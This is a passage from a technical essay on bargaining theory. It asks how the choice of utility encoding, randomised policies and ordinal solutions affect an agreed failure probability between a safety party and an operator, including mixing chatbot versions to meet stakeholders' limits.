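With the worse fallback, the choice of encoding changes the failure probability even more, by a factor of about 370 under Nash and 140 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. When utility is the probability of avoiding failure, every available policy gives the safety party at least 90% of its greatest possible gain, because even the least safe policy cuts failures from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. The Nash solution therefore picks the least safe policy, which gives the operator the maximum output. When utility is the odds of avoiding failure, the fallback hardly matters, because its odds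 of 9, 99 or 999 are all tiny compared with the safest policy's 99,999.

The choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions also matters more here. It changes the failure probability by a factor of 2.3 under the margin and 2.0 under the log-odds, so the two solutions agreed closely in the main example partly because of where the fallback was.

A better fallback narrows the range of policies that both parties would accept. With a fallback that fails in 1 run out of 1,000, the choice of encoding changes the result by a factor of 8 or 9, depending on the bargaining solution, while the choice of solution changes it by a factor of at most 1.3.

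### A different frontier

Now suppose output falls in proportion to p, as in the straight-line example, from its maximum at q = 0.01 to zero at q = 0.00001. The fallback again fails in 1 run out of 100. The first tenfold cut in q now reduces output by 90% instead of a third.

| Encoding | Nash: failure probability | Nash: output | Kalai–Smorodinsky: failure probability | Kalai–Smorodinsky: output |
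|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.50 | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.50 |
| Log-probability | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.50 | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.50 |
| Margin | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.39 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.25 |
| Log-odds | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.37 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.22 |
| Odds | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.03 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.03 |

The choice of encoding still changes the failure probability by a factor of 16, but nearly all of that comes from the odds. Without the odds, the encoding matters much less. Switching from probability to log-odds under Nash lowers the failure probability by a factor of 1.35, which is less than the factor of 1.7 from switching from Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky under log-odds. So if the odds are excluded, whether the encoding matters more than the solution depends on the frontier.

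Log-probability is still harmless because its slope depends only on p. The log-odds still count factors of ten, but they no longer lead to the midpoint because the operator no longer loses the same amount with each factor.

Real frontiers may also bend the other way. In Google's experience, one improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before it. Even if each tenfold cut in failure probability takes only ten times as much output as the last, and the three cuts together use up all the output, the early cuts take very little. The Nash solution then gives a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ under probability, 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ under log-odds and 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ under odds. All three are lower than in the main example, and the highest is again 16 times the lowest.

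The cost of safety also strongly affects engineering targets. For structures whose failure would have moderate consequences, JCSS suggests a yearly failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ where safety measures are expensive and 5 × 10⁻⁶ where they are cheap. This factor of 100 is larger than the encoding's effect in the main example. An engineer can estimate the cost of a safety measure from prices and tests, but can't use them to determine whether the safety party's utility is the probability or the log-odds.

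## Randomised policies and the case for plain probability

Expected-utility theory gives a strong argument for one of the five encodings. The argument holds if the safety party cares only whether a run meets the requirement and ranks gambles by expected utility, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

Let A be the party's utility for a run that meets the requirement, and B its lower utility for a run that violates it. A policy with satisfaction probability p then has expected utility

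pA + (1 − p)B = B + (A − B)p.

This is p with a different zero and unit, so both bargaining solutions choose the same policy as they do for plain probability. How much the party dislikes violations doesn't affect the choice. For example, if A is 0, changing B from −1 to −1,000,000 changes only the unit.

The party's attitude to risk makes no difference either. Roth (1986) explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that risk aversion shows up only in trade-offs among three or more outcomes. For example, a cautious person may prefer £40 for certain to an even chance of £100 or nothing. A single run can only succeed or fail, so there is no intermediate outcome to take for certain. Every gamble over runs is therefore some probability of success, and anyone who prefers success to failure prefers the higher probability.

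### Averaging over policies

A lottery over policies provides a second route to the same conclusion. Suppose the developer draws a policy afresh for each run, choosing one with satisfaction probability p₁ with probability w, and otherwise one with p₂. The overall satisfaction probability is wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂. From the results of the runs, nobody could tell this lottery from a single policy with the same overall probability, so a party that cares only about the requirement should value the two equally:

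f(wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂) = wf(p₁) + (1 − w)f(p₂).

Let p₁ be the highest available satisfaction probability and p₂ the lowest. As w rises from 0 to 1, the overall probability takes every value from p₂ to p₁, while the right-hand side rises linearly. The encoding f must therefore be a straight line between p₂ and p₁, which leaves only plain probability and its positive affine transformations.

The other four encodings give a lottery the wrong value. A coin flip between policies with p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 meets the requirement in 70% of runs. A party that averages log-probability treats it as equivalent to a single policy with p = 0.67. Averaging the margin gives 0.74, the log-odds 0.75 and the odds 0.83.

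### A coin flip between the least and most safe policies

These errors become much larger when failures are rare. In the small-failure example, the parties could toss a coin to choose between the least safe policy (t = 0) and the safest (t = 3). The least safe policy fails in 1% of runs and gives the maximum output, while the safest fails in 0.001% of runs and produces nothing. The coin toss therefore gives half the maximum output on average and fails in 0.50% of runs. The single policy at t = 1.5 gives the same output but fails in only 0.032% of runs, about a sixteenth as often.

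A safety party that averages log-odds barely distinguishes between the coin flip and the single policy, which have expected utilities of 8.054 and 8.059. It treats the coin flip's 5,005 expected failures per million runs as no worse than 318.

That near-indifference doesn't change the bargain under log-odds, because both solutions still choose a single policy. But when the utility is the odds, the coin flip has an expected utility of about 50,000, compared with about 3,200 for the policy at t = 1.5. Lotteries between the two extreme policies beat every policy in between, so the frontier becomes a straight line joining the extremes. This line and the disagreement point form a triangle that is symmetric once we rescale the utilities, as in the straight-line example, so both solutions choose the midpoint of the line, which is the coin flip.

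The odds give the strictest agreement of the five encodings when the parties must choose a single policy, with at most 45 failures in a million runs, but the laxest when they can randomise, with 5,005 under both solutions. The randomised agreement is a coin flip, which the parties choose for its large average odds. The policy that Nash's solution chooses under plain probability fails about a third as often as the coin flip and produces 74% of the maximum output instead of 50%.

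Lotteries have a different effect in the straight-line example, where output falls at a constant rate as p rises. The next table gives the overall satisfaction probability for this example, with a cap of 0.999.

| Encoding | Nash, single policy | Nash, lotteries allowed | Kalai–Smorodinsky, single policy | Kalai–Smorodinsky, lotteries allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
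| Log-probability | 0.413 | 0.413 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Margin | 0.494 | 0.549 | 0.654 | 0.549 |
| Log-odds | 0.476 | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.550 |
| Odds | 0.999 | 0.550 | 0.970 | 0.550 |

When lotteries are allowed, the odds, the log-odds and the margin all give almost exactly the plain-probability result. Under log-odds, for example, the parties randomise roughly evenly between a policy with p = 0.11 and one with p = 0.999. The expected utility of such a lottery is linear in its weights, and therefore in the overall p. Log-probability is the exception. Because it is concave everywhere, a party that uses it never gains from randomising here, so its lower result does not change.

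### What goes wrong without lotteries

A party that uses the odds could object that it never meant to average them. It could instead calculate a lottery's overall satisfaction probability and then convert that to odds, which would make the coin flip worth 199 instead of about 50,000. This would remove the strange result, but the feasible set would lose the convexity that the bargaining theory assumes. The same happens if the parties refuse to randomise, perhaps because no regulator would certify a randomised system.

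Without convexity, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions may not select a policy. Suppose only two policies are available, one giving the parties gains of 2 and 1 and the other giving them 1 and 2. The problem is symmetric, so Nash's axioms require equal gains, which neither policy provides. The two policies also have the same Nash product, and neither lies on the Kalai–Smorodinsky line of equal fractions. An even lottery between them would solve the problem by giving each party an expected gain of 1.5.

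The consequences are less drastic when the policies form a continuous range. In the small-failure example, with the odds as the utility and only single policies allowed, each formula still gives one answer, but Nash's axioms no longer uniquely determine Nash's answer. The usual proof rescales the utilities so that the chosen agreement is (1, 1), then uses lotteries to rule out any agreement whose utilities add up to more than 2. Here, the rescaled utilities of the policy at t = 0 add up to 6.9. Multiplying the gains therefore needs a different justification.

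Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, offer a rule that doesn't need a convex set. Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, it divides each party's gain by that party's greatest possible gain, but it maximises the sum of these fractions instead of making them equal. The policy it selects still depends on the encoding. In the small-failure example, it selects a failure probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻³ under plain probability. Under log-odds it selects almost the same policy, but by a tiny margin, because the sum lies between 1 and 1.001 for every policy on the frontier. Under odds, the safest and least safe policies tie for the largest sum.

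### An arbitrator who maximises expected utility

Peitler and Schlag prefer their rule because the two standard solutions conflict with expected utility in another way. They show that an arbitrator who evaluates agreements on behalf of both parties and satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions cannot always choose the Nash outcome, or always choose the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. They describe the result as well known and include a short proof.

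The parties can agree on a first option worth (1, 0), a second worth (0, 1), or any lottery between them, and disagreement is worth (0, 0). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select (0.5, 0.5), which a fair coin flip provides. The arbitrator must therefore strictly prefer the coin flip to either option. But under expected utility, the coin flip is worth the average of the two options, which cannot be higher than both.

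The coin flip between the extreme policies in the small-failure example has this structure. Measured by expected odds, each extreme gives one party its maximum gain and the other party nothing. An arbitrator who adds up the fractions of their maximum gains that the parties receive is indifferent among the two extremes and every lottery between them, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select only the fair coin flip.

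This doesn't undermine the derivation of plain probability, which concerns one party's preferences and not the arbitrator's. It does limit the appeal to rationality, because a person who insists on expected utility for the safety party and then applies Nash's product has accepted a group choice that expected utility rules out. One can defend that combination on the grounds that the coin flip gives both parties a fair chance, and that fairness matters when dividing gains between people. Peitler and Schlag think the arbitrator should be rational too, so they give up both solutions.

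### Requirements that span many runs

The derivation assumes that the party cares about each run separately. But a party whose project would end at the first violation cares about getting through every run without one. If there are 1,000 independent runs, a fixed policy achieves this with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰, so the party's expected utility is affine in p¹⁰⁰⁰ rather than in p.

In the small-failure example with single policies, the Nash solution has a failure probability of 1.6 × 10⁻³ if the party cares about one run at a time. This falls to 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ if it cares about getting through 1,000 runs, and to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ for 10,000 runs. The 1,000-run case happens to give nearly the same agreement as log-odds. The argument for plain probability therefore supports using the probability of whatever event the party cares about, and a requirement written for a single run may not describe that event.

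The timing of the lottery now matters. If the developer tosses a coin between the two extreme policies before every run, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is 0.7%. If the developer tosses it once and keeps the chosen policy, the chance is about 50%, because the safest policy nearly always produces 1,000 clean runs and the least safe almost never does. The single policy at t = 1.5 produces them 73% of the time.

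A party that uses the odds as its utility because it values every extra run of expected lifespan equally would rationally take the one-time coin flip. The flip gives about 50,000 runs on average, but it carries an even chance of a system that lasts only 100 runs on average. Probably few people who choose the odds as a safety score have this gamble in mind.

### Violations that differ in severity

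The other assumption about outcomes is that all violations are equally bad. If they aren't, the party's expected loss is the failure probability multiplied by the average harm of a failure. Utility is still affine in p if that average is the same under every policy, but not if safer policies also change the kind of failure that remains.

Engineers may well fix the frequent, mild failures first, so the failures that remain would be more harmful on average. Suppose the average harm per failure in the small-failure example is 400 units at t = 0, 3,000 at t = 1, 20,000 at t = 2 and 100,000 at t = 3. Multiplying by the failure probabilities gives expected harms per run of 4, 3, 2 and 1 units. Each tenfold cut in failures removes one unit of expected harm, so a party that minimises expected harm behaves almost as if its utility were the log-odds.

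It would also be right to treat the coin flip between the extremes as equivalent to the policy at t = 1.5, if that policy has an expected harm of 2.5 units. The coin flip fails 16 times as often, but nearly all its failures are mild ones from the policy at t = 0.

An engineer who feels that each extra nine is worth the same may be responding to a real difference in how severe the failures are. But log-odds are only a proxy for severity here, and would be the wrong utility if the remaining failures were no worse than the ones already fixed. Using expected harm directly avoids this problem, and expected harm is affine in probabilities, as the original argument requires.

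### Preferences that weight probabilities

One can also reject expected utility itself, as Yaari's dual theory does. Economists have developed such alternatives partly because, as Houba, Tieman and Brinksma (1996), in *The Nash- and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution for Decision Weight Utility Functions*, note, people in many experiments violate at least one of expected utility's axioms. In rank-dependent utility, which includes Yaari's theory as a special case, a person has both a utility function for outcomes and a weighting function h for probabilities. A policy with satisfaction probability p is then worth

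B + (A − B)h(p),

so h is again the encoding.

Peters and Köbberling, in *The Effect of Decision Weights in Bargaining Problems*, distinguish two kinds of risk aversion. Utility risk aversion comes from the shape of the utility function, and probabilistic risk aversion comes from the weighting function. The two can have opposite effects on bargaining. As Driesen and colleagues summarise the result for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a player benefits from an opponent who is more risk-averse in utility or less risk-averse in probability. For a safety requirement, this agrees with the direction theorem, because probabilistic risk aversion makes h convex.

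The choices of a party that cares only about the requirement give no evidence about the shape of h, even though the argument above seems to allow any increasing encoding. With only two possible outcomes, any increasing h(p) ranks all gambles in the same order as p. A party with h(p) = p and a party with h(p) = p⁵ would therefore make the same choices between any two policies or lotteries over policies, provided they judge a lottery by its overall p. Roth observes that virtually all the known departures from expected utility involve three or more riskless alternatives, so they cannot occur when there are only two.

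*On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson, 1992) makes this precise by defining a solution directly from preferences over lotteries instead of utilities. In Volij and Winter's statement of it, an agreement x is the solution if it meets the following condition for every other agreement y and every probability r. If either party prefers y with probability r, and disagreement otherwise, to x for certain, then the other party likes x with probability r, and disagreement otherwise, at least as much as y for certain. When both parties maximise expected utility, this solution is the same as Nash's.

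Let the safety party propose p in place of the agreed p*, with d the satisfaction probability at disagreement. It would take the risk if rp + (1 − r)d exceeds p*, which means that r exceeds (p* − d)/(p − d). No weighting function appears in this condition. If the operator maximises its expected gain g, it can answer the challenge when rg(p*) is at least g(p). It can answer every such challenge only if

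(p* − d)g(p*) ≥ (p − d)g(p).

The same condition applies to the operator's challenges. The agreement therefore maximises the Nash product with plain probability as the safety party's utility, even if that party doesn't follow expected utility. So in this case, probability weighting is not a reason to use a different encoding.

Volij and Winter define a second version, suited to Yaari's theory, in which the challenger accepts a fraction of an agreement's payoff instead of a chance of receiving all of it. This version does reflect how people weight probabilities. Volij and Winter connect the two versions to a game in which the parties take turns making offers. If the pressure to agree comes from a risk that talks break down, the outcome approaches Rubinstein and colleagues' solution as that risk shrinks. If it comes from impatience, the outcome approaches the second version. But the second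 version needs a divisible payoff, such as money, and a met requirement cannot be divided.

A weighting function does have meaning once the safety party also cares about money. Suppose the party would pay £1,000 to raise p from 0.99 to 1 but only £100 to raise it from 0.50 to 0.51. For small sums, expected utility predicts that the two amounts will be about equal. A party that consistently chooses this way values certainty in a way that plain probability leaves out, and an arbitrator would have to decide whether to respect that preference or treat it as a mistake.

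### Mixing versions of an AI system

Developers already randomise between versions of AI systems, for example by sending a share of conversations to each. Choo and colleagues see this as a way to satisfy requirements that no single version meets. In one of their examples, three stakeholders score three options, and each option falls short of at least one stakeholder's threshold. A lottery over the options with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15% gives the stakeholders expected scores of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, above their thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. Choo and colleagues assume expected utility because they need a principled way to evaluate lotteries, and they point out that reinforcement learning makes the same assumption in maximising average reward.

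The choice of score can decide whether such a lottery seems to exist. Teh and Goldberg's *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* describes a cautious chatbot that gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests, and a permissive one with rates of 0.9% and 3%. A safety team allows 0.5% harmful replies, a customer allows 10% refusals and a regulator allows 0.3% harmful replies. To meet the regulator's limit, the developer must send at least 75% of conversations to the cautious version, but the customer's limit allows at most 58%, so no mixture satisfies everyone.

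If the regulator instead averaged the log-odds of avoiding a harmful reply, and kept the same 0.3% limit for a single version, it would accept any mixture that sends at least slightly more than half of conversations to the cautious version. A mixture with 55% would then count as acceptable to all three stakeholders, although it gives harmful replies to 0.46% of risky prompts.

When no lottery satisfies every stakeholder, Teh and Goldberg look for the least bad one. For each stakeholder, they measure the straight-line distance from the chosen lottery to the boundary between the lotteries that stakeholder accepts and those it rejects. They use distances rather than a count of the stakeholders who reject the lottery because a count treats small and large violations alike. They then combine the distances with a power mean, an average with an adjustable exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary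 average, and higher exponents give more weight to the largest violation.

With two versions, a party's violation is the distance √2 times the difference between the chosen share of conversations and the nearest share acceptable to that party. If the developer sends 75% of conversations to the cautious version, only the customer has a violation, of 0.24. If it sends 58%, only the regulator does, also of 0.24. The largest violation is minimised at a share of two thirds, where the customer and the regulator each have a violation of 0.12. The harmful-reply rate is then 0.37% and the refusal rate 11%.

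The distances depend on which versions are available. Suppose the developer adds a third version that gives harmful replies to 5% of risky prompts and refuses 1% of harmless requests. The best mixture never uses this version, but adding it stretches the range of the regulator's scores much more than the customer's. A given excess of harmful replies therefore counts for about 6.6 times less than before, while a given excess of refusals counts for only 1.3 times less. The mixture that minimises the largest violation now sends 61% of conversations to the cautious version instead of 67%, and the harmful-reply rate rises to 0.41%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is similarly sensitive to policies that nobody intends to run.

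Acceptance decisions don't always determine the distances either. Teh and Goldberg prove that some stakeholders' answers are consistent with infinitely many boundaries, even if the developer can ask about every lottery. This happens when a stakeholder rejects at least two versions and every version it accepts only just reaches its threshold. The developer then knows which lotteries the stakeholder accepts, but not how quickly its violation grows outside that set. For such stakeholders, Teh and Goldberg plan for the largest violation that fits the answers.

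### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Experimenters have used the two-outcome argument to test bargaining theory. Utility from money is hard to observe, so Roth and Michael Malouf had people bargain over lottery tickets. Each player could win a personal prize or get nothing, and a player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning. If the players did not agree in time, neither could win. Setting each player's utility at 1 for the prize and 0 for nothing makes expected utility equal to the probability of winning, just as the same scale makes the safety party's utility equal to p.

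*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982) reports the results of Roth and Malouf's first experiment of this kind, from 1979. Players sat at separate computer terminals, sent each other typed messages and never learned who their opponents were. Each played four games. Some players knew both prizes, while others knew only their own. In two games, player 2 could receive at most 60% of the tickets. The table gives player 1's average lead, in percentage points of tickets, alongside the predictions of three theories.

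| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Player 2's limit | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal expected money | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | none | 0 | 0 | 50 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 0 | 25 | 50 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally in all four games, as Nash's solution predicts. The 60% limit made little difference to them, although the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give 62.5% of the tickets to player 1. When players knew both prizes and the prizes differed, the player with the smaller prize received more tickets. Changing a prize changes only the unit of that player's utility, so under scale invariance it should not affect the division of tickets.

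An equal split doesn't prove that people follow Nash's solution, because they may divide equally whatever they are bargaining over. Roth and Malouf separated these explanations using chips worth fixed sums of money. In some games, the players could share 100 chips one for one. In others, player 1 could get up to 150 chips or player 2 up to 75, so player 1 gave up two chips for each one player 2 received. In the unrestricted version of these games, scale invariance predicts an average of 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2. Players who knew only the value of their own chips mostly took 50 each. When both knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much, agreements moved towards equal amounts of money.

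Knowing a number that describes the opponent's prize is also not enough to affect bargaining. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews an experiment that described prizes in chips but hid the chips' value from the opponent. Knowing how many chips the other player could win had no significant effect, although the same information about money did. In another experiment, one player could win $20 and the other $5. According to Roth, agreements clustered at an equal split of the tickets and, only if the $5 player knew both prizes, also at a 20–80 split in that player's favour, which gives both players the same expected winnings. The rate of disagreement reached 33% when only the $5 player knew both prizes and did not know that the other player lacked this information.

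Roth and Schoumaker explain such results by what players expect their opponents to accept. A player who has won 80% of the money in many earlier games, and whose opponent knows this, can credibly hold out for 80% again. In their own experiment, players with different expectations ended up with different payoffs, although the utilities available to them were the same.

Lottery tickets remove differences in risk attitude, so testing the effect of those differences requires another design. Volij and Winter describe the evidence as very small and weak. They cite experiments published in 1988 by Keith Murnighan, Roth and Françoise Schoumaker, which mildly supported the prediction that risk aversion is a disadvantage. The players risked a breakdown because they faced a strict deadline, and under that kind of risk Yaari's theory makes the same prediction as expected utility. The experiments therefore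 can't show which theory describes bargainers better, or whether people who bargain over money weight probabilities.

For a safety requirement, the stakes if a run violates it correspond to the prize. The two-outcome derivation treats the stakes as a choice of units, so a dispute about a robot that might scratch a wall has the same solution as one about a robot that might injure somebody, if the probabilities and the operator's outputs are the same. The students in these experiments took the stakes into account once they knew them, but copying their behaviour would not obviously improve safety. Equalising expected winnings gives more tickets to the player with less to gain, so applied to two safety requirements, it would give the less important one the higher probability of being satisfied.

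## Solutions that do not depend on the encoding

If the parties can't agree on an encoding, they could look for a bargaining solution that picks the same policy under every encoding. Such a solution is ordinally invariant, meaning that applying an increasing function to each party's utility never changes the selected policy, even if the function differs between parties. Nash's scale invariance is the special case in which the functions change only the zero and the unit. Kıbrıs explains that the feasible set no longer has to be convex in this setting.

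### Why two parties cannot have one

Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, argued that a theory of bargaining needs more than a ranking of outcomes from each party. The proof, which appeared in print in 1969, is short. Suppose disagreement gives (0, 0), the frontier is the line u₁ + u₂ = 1, and a solution picks the agreement at (a, 1 − a). Now re-encode both utilities:

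u₁ becomes u₁², and u₂ becomes 1 − (1 − u₂)².

Both functions increase from 0 to 1 as the old utility goes from 0 to 1, so neither party's ranking of the agreements changes. The agreement that was at (a, 1 − a) is now at (a², 1 − a²). These utilities still add up to 1, so the frontier is the same line, and the disagreement point is still (0, 0).

Since the two problems have the same feasible set and disagreement point, the solution must pick the same point (a, 1 − a) in both. But ordinal invariance requires it to pick the same agreement, whose utilities are now (a², 1 − a²). Both requirements can hold only if a = a², so a is 0 or 1 and one party gets everything. An equal split fails, for example, because the agreement that used to give each party 0.5 now gives them 0.25 and 0.75.

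The same argument works on any frontier that slopes downwards throughout, because however one re-encodes the first party's utility, one can choose a re-encoding for the second party that puts every agreement back on the curve. Safra and Samet note in *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players* that the proof leaves only four ordinal solutions. In the straight-line example, these are the fallback, the safest policy (p = 1, with no output), the least safe policy (p = 0.1, with an output of 0.9) and the ideal point, which no policy reaches.

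The result is less surprising given that the rankings stay the same whether the first tenfold cut in failures reduces output by 1% or by 90%. In both cases, the safety party prefers every safer policy and the operator every more productive one, so their rankings alone do not identify a middle policy. *Utility comparison and the theory of games* states that the argument does not depend on probabilities or uncertainty. It also leaves open some "intriguing intermediate systems" of utility between the ordinal and the cardinal.

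### Asking for less

In the running examples, the operator's utility is its output, so only the safety party's encoding is in doubt. One could therefore require the solution to be invariant only to re-encodings of the safety party's utility. (Kıbrıs mentions work by Calvo and Peters on bargaining between ordinal and cardinal players.) If the parties choose among single policies, this requirement almost determines the solution. One can re-encode the safety party's utility as 1 minus the operator's fraction of its greatest possible gain. Every frontier then becomes the same straight line, so an efficient solution that also does not depend on the zero and unit of the operator's utility must give the operator the same fraction in every problem.

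If that fraction is one half, the solution is p = 0.55 in the straight-line example and a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ in the small-failure example, under all five encodings. But one half is hard to justify. Symmetry requires one half when the frontier is u₁ + u₂ = 1 and 71% when it is the quarter circle u₁² + u₂² = 1, so no fixed fraction satisfies symmetry on every frontier. The result also now depends entirely on the operator's utility scale. If the operator's utility were the square root of output, half of its greatest gain would correspond to a quarter of the maximum output, and the failure probability in the small-failure example would be 5.6 × 10⁻⁵.

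Another solution is to restrict the parties to a finite list of policies, for which Kıbrıs notes that many ordinally invariant rules exist. Radzvilas (2017), in *Relative Benefit Equilibrating Bargaining Solution and the Ordinal Interpretation of Gauthier’s Arbitration*, proposes one by adapting David Gauthier's arbitration scheme, which compared the parties' concessions in utility. The difficulty is that the outcome can then depend on which policies are listed, much as it depended on the encoding. A simpler rule shows this. It counts, for each policy, how many others each party likes less, and chooses the policy whose smaller count is largest. If the policies have satisfaction probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, the rule picks the middle one, 0.55. If an engineer adds four almost identical policies at about 0.99, it picks 0.75.

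One can also weaken the invariance requirement. Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (1977) showed that any two-party solution satisfying four conditions, one of them about sequences of bargaining problems, must equalise the parties' gains on some pair of utility scales. Someone then has to choose the scales, and choosing the safety party's scale means choosing how to encode the safety requirement as a utility.

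### Three parties

With three parties, Shapley's re-encoding no longer works. Suppose the frontier is u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 1 and we square the first two utilities. The pairs (0.5, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3) both leave the third party with 0.4. After squaring, the first pair adds up to 0.26 and the second to 0.18, so keeping the same frontier would require a function that maps 0.4 to both 0.74 and 0.82, which is impossible. Kıbrıs credits Yves Sprumont with the general result that no such construction exists for more than two parties.

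Shapley also found a solution for three parties, now known as the Shapley–Shubik solution because it first appeared in a book by Martin Shubik. Suppose three parties each have a safety requirement and must divide a testing budget. A party that gets a share s of the budget has its requirement met with probability 0.1 + 0.9s, and without an agreement all three probabilities stay at 0.1. If we measure each party's gain by its share, the construction runs as follows:

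1. Start at the disagreement point, (0, 0, 0).
2. Find the three levels x₁, x₂ and x₃ for which (0, x₂, x₃), (x₁, 0, x₃) and (x₁, x₂, 0) all lie on the frontier. Any two parties can have these levels if the third gets only its starting level. Here each level is 1/2.
3. Use (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) as the new starting point, although no agreement provides it, and repeat. The next levels are 1/4, then 3/8, then 5/16, and they close in on 1/3.

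Each party therefore gets a third of the budget and a satisfaction probability of 0.4.

Every step depends only on whether certain combinations lie on the frontier. Re-encoding a party's utility relabels the points and the frontier together, so it does not change which combinations lie there. If the first party switches from plain probability to log-probability, its satisfaction probability remains 0.4. The switch would lower it to 0.308 under Nash's solution and to 0.258 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

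The same procedure does not converge with two parties. When the frontier is the line u₁ + u₂ = 1, the first step leads from (0, 0) to the ideal point (1, 1), the second leads back to (0, 0), and the steps keep alternating between these two points. A safety party and an operator could therefore use the procedure only by adding a third party.

### Four parties or more

Safra and Samet call the point found in step 2 a ground point. They proved that at least one exists for four or more parties, but there may be several, and choosing one of them could reintroduce a dependence on the encoding. They therefore build a new point from all of them. If the starting point is feasible, each party gets its lowest level among the ground points, and if the starting point lies beyond the frontier, each gets its highest. An increasing function never changes which of several numbers is lowest or highest, so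 the result is still invariant, which would not be true of an average. Repeating the step leads to a point on the frontier.

There are other solutions of this kind. Samet and Safra (2005), in *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players*, constructed a continuous range of ordinally invariant, efficient and symmetric solutions. A group that insists on all three properties therefore still has to choose among solutions.

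### Which of Nash's axioms has to go

Nash's four axioms single out one solution, but Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, shows that no solution satisfies them all if scale invariance is strengthened to ordinal invariance. Kıbrıs treats efficiency and symmetry as more basic than independence of irrelevant alternatives, and weakens the latter.

In one example of this conflict, three parties divide 24 units of utility and the Shapley–Shubik solution gives them 8 each. Some agreements then become unavailable, all of them worse for the first party than for the other two. The second and third parties could get 12 each before, with nothing for the first, but now they can get only 10 each. The agreement (8, 8, 8) is still available, but the solution now gives the first party more than 9. Each party's best possible outcome is the same as before, so the Shapley–Shubik solution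 also violates the weaker condition that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies. Kıbrıs proves that no ordinally invariant, efficient and symmetric solution satisfies even this weaker condition.

Nash's condition can instead be weakened to require the same choice only if every frontier point used in the Shapley–Shubik construction remains available. For three parties, the Shapley–Shubik solution is then the only one that satisfies all four conditions. Kıbrıs shows that the conditions become contradictory again if even one of those points need not remain available. This uniqueness result is less impressive than Nash's, because the new condition would be hard to motivate without already having the construction in mind. Kıbrıs does interpret the points as extending the idea of dictatorship from single parties to coalitions.

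### Bargaining in stages

O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004), in *Bargaining with an agenda*, found an ordinal solution for two parties. It needs an agenda as an extra input, meaning a family of feasible sets that grows as the parties settle more issues. Their examples include annual labour contracts and peace talks that cover territory, then economics, then other matters. The agreement at each stage becomes the disagreement point for the next.

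Suppose the feasible set grows by a very small amount. The new piece of frontier within reach is almost straight, and on a straight frontier the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both pick the midpoint. The parties' small gains are therefore in the same ratio as the rate at which they can trade utility along the frontier. If f(u) is the stage at which the utilities u = (u₁, …, uₙ) first become available, party i's utility rises at the rate

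1/[n × ∂f/∂uᵢ],

where n is the number of parties. Adding up the small gains gives the whole path of agreements.

The path doesn't depend on the encoding because smooth functions are nearly straight over short distances. Near a utility of 0.4, squaring turns a gain of 0.010 into one of about 0.008, which amounts to a change of unit and so doesn't affect Nash's solution. O'Neill and colleagues derived ordinal invariance from Nash's weaker scale invariance, together with efficiency, symmetry, a continuity condition and the requirement that bargaining can restart from any interim agreement.

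The outcome does depend on the agenda. In the small-failure example, let s run from 0 to 1 during the talks. Suppose that at stage s the parties can have up to 3s tenfold cuts in failures with no output, an output of s with no cuts, or any combination on the straight line between. They end with 1.5 cuts and a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. If output becomes available later, so that its limit at stage s is s² instead of s, they end with two cuts and a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. If cuts become available later instead, with a limit of 3s² while the limit on output stays at s, they end with one cut and a failure probability of 10⁻³. The final frontier is the same in all three cases, so whoever sets the agenda can change the failure probability tenfold, and O'Neill and colleagues take the agenda as given.

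### Using directions instead of utilities

Gupta and colleagues took a different approach, in which a mediator never sees any utilities. For each party, the mediator knows its favourite policy and, at any policy under discussion, the direction in which the party would most like to move. Their method, the Direction-based Bargaining Solution (DiBS), starts at some policy x and repeatedly replaces it with

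x + α × [D₁(x)v₁(x) + D₂(x)v₂(x) + …].

Here vᵢ(x) is a unit vector in party i's preferred direction, Dᵢ(x) is the distance from x to party i's favourite policy, and α is a step size. A party pulls harder the further the current policy x is from its favourite.

The proof of invariance uses the chain rule. The preferred direction is the gradient of the party's utility u, scaled to length 1. Replacing u with k(u), where k has a positive slope, multiplies the gradient by the positive number k′(u), and scaling to length 1 cancels this factor. The favourite policy also stays the same, so every step of the procedure is unchanged.

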